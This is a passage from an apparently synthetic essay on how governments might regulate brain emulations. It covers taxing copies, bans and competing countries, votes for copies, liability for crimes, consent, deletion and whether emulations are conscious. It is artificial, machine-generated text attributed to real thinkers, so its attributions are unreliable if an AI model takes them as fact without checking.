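| $5,000 | $25,000 | 216,000 | $1.08 billion | $1.75 billion |
| $11,000 | $31,000 | 154,000 | $1.69 billion | $1.69 billion |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | 51,000 | $2.03 billion | $1.40 billion |

At $11,000, the tax raises just enough to compensate the original lawyers, and clients still pay 84 per cent less than before. A ban would protect the lawyers equally well, but clients would still pay the old prices and it would raise no revenue.

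Whether a tax on copies could raise enough to compensate the lawyers depends on how much more legal work clients buy when it gets cheaper. If the price elasticity of demand is 1 or less, no such tax could. The government would have to tax the clients too, since they gain most from the cheaper work.

Hanson noted that the tax also takes from the poor and gives to the rich if each copy counts as a person. In the third row, a copy that lives on $20,000 pays $11,000 towards restoring its original's income to $200,000. The science-fiction writer David Brin, who commented on the debate, thought such a tax could also be used to favour people who invest a lot in a few descendants over those who make as many copies as possible.

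A tax works only if the government can find the copies. Eugen Leitl, another member of the mailing list, doubted that anyone could regulate emulations against their will. An emulation that needed the estimated 20,000 H100s would be very hard to hide. If hardware improved until an emulation could run on a machine that fitted in a cupboard, inspectors would have to look inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that examines everything, reports any crime and then forgets the visit, much like the treaty inspectors Shulman had proposed earlier.

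### One country that says yes

Hanson expected that a ban without a world government would only delay uploads, because some country would develop them anyway. If that country started with 1 per cent of world output and grew at 45 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew at 4.3 per cent, the two rates in Hanson's growth model, it would produce as much as all other countries combined in about 11 years. During that time, its lawyers would offer contracts at $20,000 a year to clients whose own governments tax or forbid copies.

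The other countries could still refuse to buy the work emulations do and, more importantly, refuse to sell the advanced chips they run on, which very few factories can make. Such a boycott might delay a small country for years. It would do little against a country that made its own chips, and every government that joined would be tempted to be the first to leave. A moderate tax may be easier to enforce than a ban, because people would gain less by moving copies abroad.

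The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski sees some good in this competition. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), he worries that a ban could hand the business to unscrupulous black-market operators. He would let emulations choose their citizenship or hire competing protection agencies, so that governments and firms profit by treating them well. But an emulation that earns only its upkeep can't afford protection, and it can't move to a better country if the owner of its computer won't release the file.

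### Would waiting help?

Hanson also argued that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held uploading back. If prices halved every two years, a budget that could run 1,000 copies today could run about a million after 20 years. Copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

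This argument fails if the delay also slows computer hardware. It is weaker if scanning becomes cheap during the wait, because thousands of people could then become uploads at once. The change would still be sudden, but less unequal. A government could also use the extra years to give shares to people who own nothing, although governments have failed to act on longer warnings.

Hughes mainly wanted to slow the transition after it began, which is compatible with starting early. A government could allow the first emulation as soon as scientists could make it, then limit growth in the number of copies to perhaps 10 per cent a year. Workers would have time to adjust, and the first clans could not take over the labour market in a month. The limit would still need enforcement abroad.

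### Living together or apart

Hanson wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people and use the same banks and courts, because he thought this would help keep the peace. He wrote that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because they have tall friends and partly because blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. He therefore warned against banishing uploads to space, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. The warning about heavy taxes limits how far a government can follow his own advice to tax copies.

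Differences in speed could separate humans and emulations even without any law. If a human takes a minute to answer a question, an emulation running a thousand times faster experiences a wait of almost 17 hours, and few friendships would survive such delays. Identical copies might also have less to fear than short people do from a precedent for dividing people by their traits, since the copies could not easily be divided by a trait such as hair color. Integration should work best if emulations run at roughly human speed and clans of copies remain small and varied.

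Russell Wallace proposed separate regions for uploads and biological humans, with a friendly AI to stop either side from interfering with the other. Hughes replied that outsiders sometimes have good reason to intervene, for instance when a region abuses its own residents. He also thought that an AI strong enough to police both regions would rule them, and that it would be a monarch unless people could replace it.

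### Votes

These questions would hardly arise under present law, because an emulation would not be a legal person. Kanpai, Prabhananda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of Arnim Zola's Mind Upload into a Computer* that legal personality begins at birth in both the German and Thai civil codes. But legislatures have also made companies legal persons, and could do the same for emulations.

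If each copy had a vote, a candidate in a country of 100 million voters could win any election by making 101 million copies of herself. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that governments must either change the one-person, one-vote rule or control the creation of minds. Giving each clan (a person and all their copies) one vote would prevent this, but a million copies who had lived apart for thirty years would then share a single vote.

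Hughes suggested a parliament with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. The 101 million copies would control the second chamber and have one vote in the first. Neither side could pass a law without the other, which protects both but might produce permanent deadlock. Alternatively, a person's vote could be divided whenever she copies herself. This would remove the incentive to make copies before an election, but after ten doublings each descendant would have less than a thousandth of a vote because of choices its ancestors made.

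All these schemes need a way to count people. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) discusses the problem that "fission-fusion monsters", beings that can divide and merge at will, pose for any system of individual rights. Giulio Prisco, another commentator on the 2007 debate, expected ordinary people to become rather like this, copying themselves and pasting memories from one mind to another. If he was right, tax inspectors would struggle to count the copies.

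### Crimes, debts and property

It seems fair to hold every copy responsible for a crime its original committed before the copying. Each remembers doing it, and otherwise a thief could escape punishment by making a copy and deleting the original. Responsibility is harder to assign for crimes committed after the split. Hanson mentioned making the whole family of copies liable, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $1 million of damage, the insurance could cost little more than $100 per copy per year. But nobody can insure a copy against serving another copy's prison sentence.

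In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a conscious AI called Shriya who backs up her mind once a year. She makes a backup in March, commits crimes in July and is then destroyed, and technicians restore her from the March file. The restored Shriya can't remember the crimes. She could also argue that if the March file had been put into a second body straight away, nobody would blame that copy for what the first Shriya did in July. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's post suggested considering deterrence, because if restored people always went free, anyone could save a backup, rob a bank for their family and arrange to be destroyed.

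Punishing individual members of a superorganism may not deter them, because they already accept deletion. Bostrom and Shulman would aim the penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created it. Companies could also misuse copies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, warns that a firm could create an AI with legal personality, have it take the risky decisions and let it fail when they went wrong. A firm could use a copy with no assets in the same way.

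Contracts and property raise similar problems. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage binds both copies, and whether copies start with equal shares of the original's property. He also asks about inactive backups. If a stored file could inherit, a person could keep money from creditors by making backups and claiming that the backups owned most of it. A simple rule would leave all debts and property with one named copy unless the parties agreed otherwise in writing, much as Hanson's lawyer keeps her job and her spouse.

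### Consent

A copy remembers agreeing to the copying, but the person who agreed may never have imagined waking up as the copy. Bostrom and Shulman say employers should have to get an emulation's informed consent, but they don't think consent is enough. One unusually obliging person could agree to everything and be copied into an enormous exploited workforce.

Consent to the first scan is also a problem. Marinotti and Lubin (2021) discuss the television series *Upload*, in which a dying man on a hospital trolley accepts a company's terms of service, giving up his legal personality and his right to own property. Real volunteers for a fatal scan may well be close to death too. A law could require them to sign months in advance, with a lawyer present, and forbid any contract that made the emulation someone's property.

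Legal rights may not protect a mind that someone else can edit. Chomanski notes that Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, suggested giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. This would make abuse harder. It would also discourage lenders, as would a law against evicting copies for debt, a result Hughes might have liked more than Hanson.

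### Pausing, resetting and deleting

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. An emulation can undergo some of these harms without the others, so he speaks of partial deaths.

| Action | What the emulation loses | What the law would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing it | Time with people it knows | Who must restart it, and when |
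| Resetting it to a backup | Everything since the backup | How much loss counts as serious harm |
| Deleting one of several copies | That copy's life since the split | Whether it may withdraw its consent |
| Deleting the last copy and all backups | Its whole life | Whether it was a person |

A paused emulation might as well be dead if nobody ever restarts it. Storage would cost about $840,000 a year at the earlier estimate of $70,000 a month, so a right to be stored would mean little unless somebody had to pay for it. Early scans could make this urgent, because Sandberg expects that some might produce brain-damaged emulations, whom researchers would have to look after and might have no right to switch off.

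Voluntary deletion would be harder to regulate than pausing, because a copy may agree to be deleted and later change its mind. Most countries would not enforce a contract in which a human agreed to die at a set time.

### Is anyone there?

Much of this debate matters less if emulations feel nothing. Chalmers argues that they would be conscious. He imagines a surgeon who replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job, so her behaviour never changes. If her consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. If it faded, she would at some point have only half her colour experience left and would sincerely insist that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that she would stay conscious throughout.

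The argument is persuasive, but the patient's testimony is not evidence for it, because the parts do the same job as her neurons and she would say she was conscious whether she was or not. The argument also concerns perfect replacements, which early emulations would not be. Even if an emulation is conscious, it may not be the same person as the original. Chalmers says he would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain.

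Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, is more cautious. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), he suggests that consciousness may depend on what a brain is made of, and that science might one day discover facts about personal identity that nobody can now imagine. He compares this with fatherhood, which people once judged mainly by who acted as a child's father, until genetics gave them another fact that many cared about. Schwitzgebel (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who think only biological minds can be conscious, though he doesn't rule out that they are right.

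Kent mainly asks whether a second identical life adds any value. He imagines running one happy life many times on sealed computers, with every event the same. One view is that each run is worth as much as the first, and Bostrom and Shulman agree that two runs contain twice as much experience. Another view is that repeating the life adds nothing. Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical lives are as good as a billion different ones. He adds that tiny differences between the lives, such as a slightly altered shade of red, could hardly change the answer.

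This matters to the dispute between Hanson and Hughes because, if near-identical lives add little value, a limit on copying does much less harm than Hanson feared. But his copies would mostly take different jobs and grow apart, so the objection applies best to short-lived copies that all do the same task. And if a million identical happy hours are worth no more than one, then a million identical hours of pain would seem to be no worse than one, which few people would accept.

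Sandberg advises assuming that emulations feel, because no test is likely to settle the matter. If he is wrong, a ban on torturing emulations would still do almost no harm, whereas giving votes to a billion unconscious programs could take control of governments away from humans. It therefore makes sense to protect emulations from cruelty first and grant them political rights later, on better evidence that they are conscious. Brin would wait longer, considering rights for simulated people only after their work had fed every real child. If they are conscious, that would mean accepting slavery in the meantime.

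Consciousness alone would not entitle an emulation to unlimited copying, either. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status whatever they are made of, but that easily copied minds may still need different rules on reproduction. Hughes could therefore accept Chalmers's whole argument and still keep his limits on copying.

Baum argues that uploads should not be allowed to displace humanity at all because they might not be conscious, and unconscious successors would leave nobody to enjoy what they built. He also worries that a few bombs could destroy most of a population packed into Hanson's giant cities. He sees a case for holding back the research but thinks its benefits, especially to medicine, probably outweigh the risks for now. Governments could meanwhile set different rules for animal and human emulations. Scientists could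 study disease in an emulated mouse, with its pain switched off as Sandberg recommends, long before anyone had to decide whether to allow a human copy.
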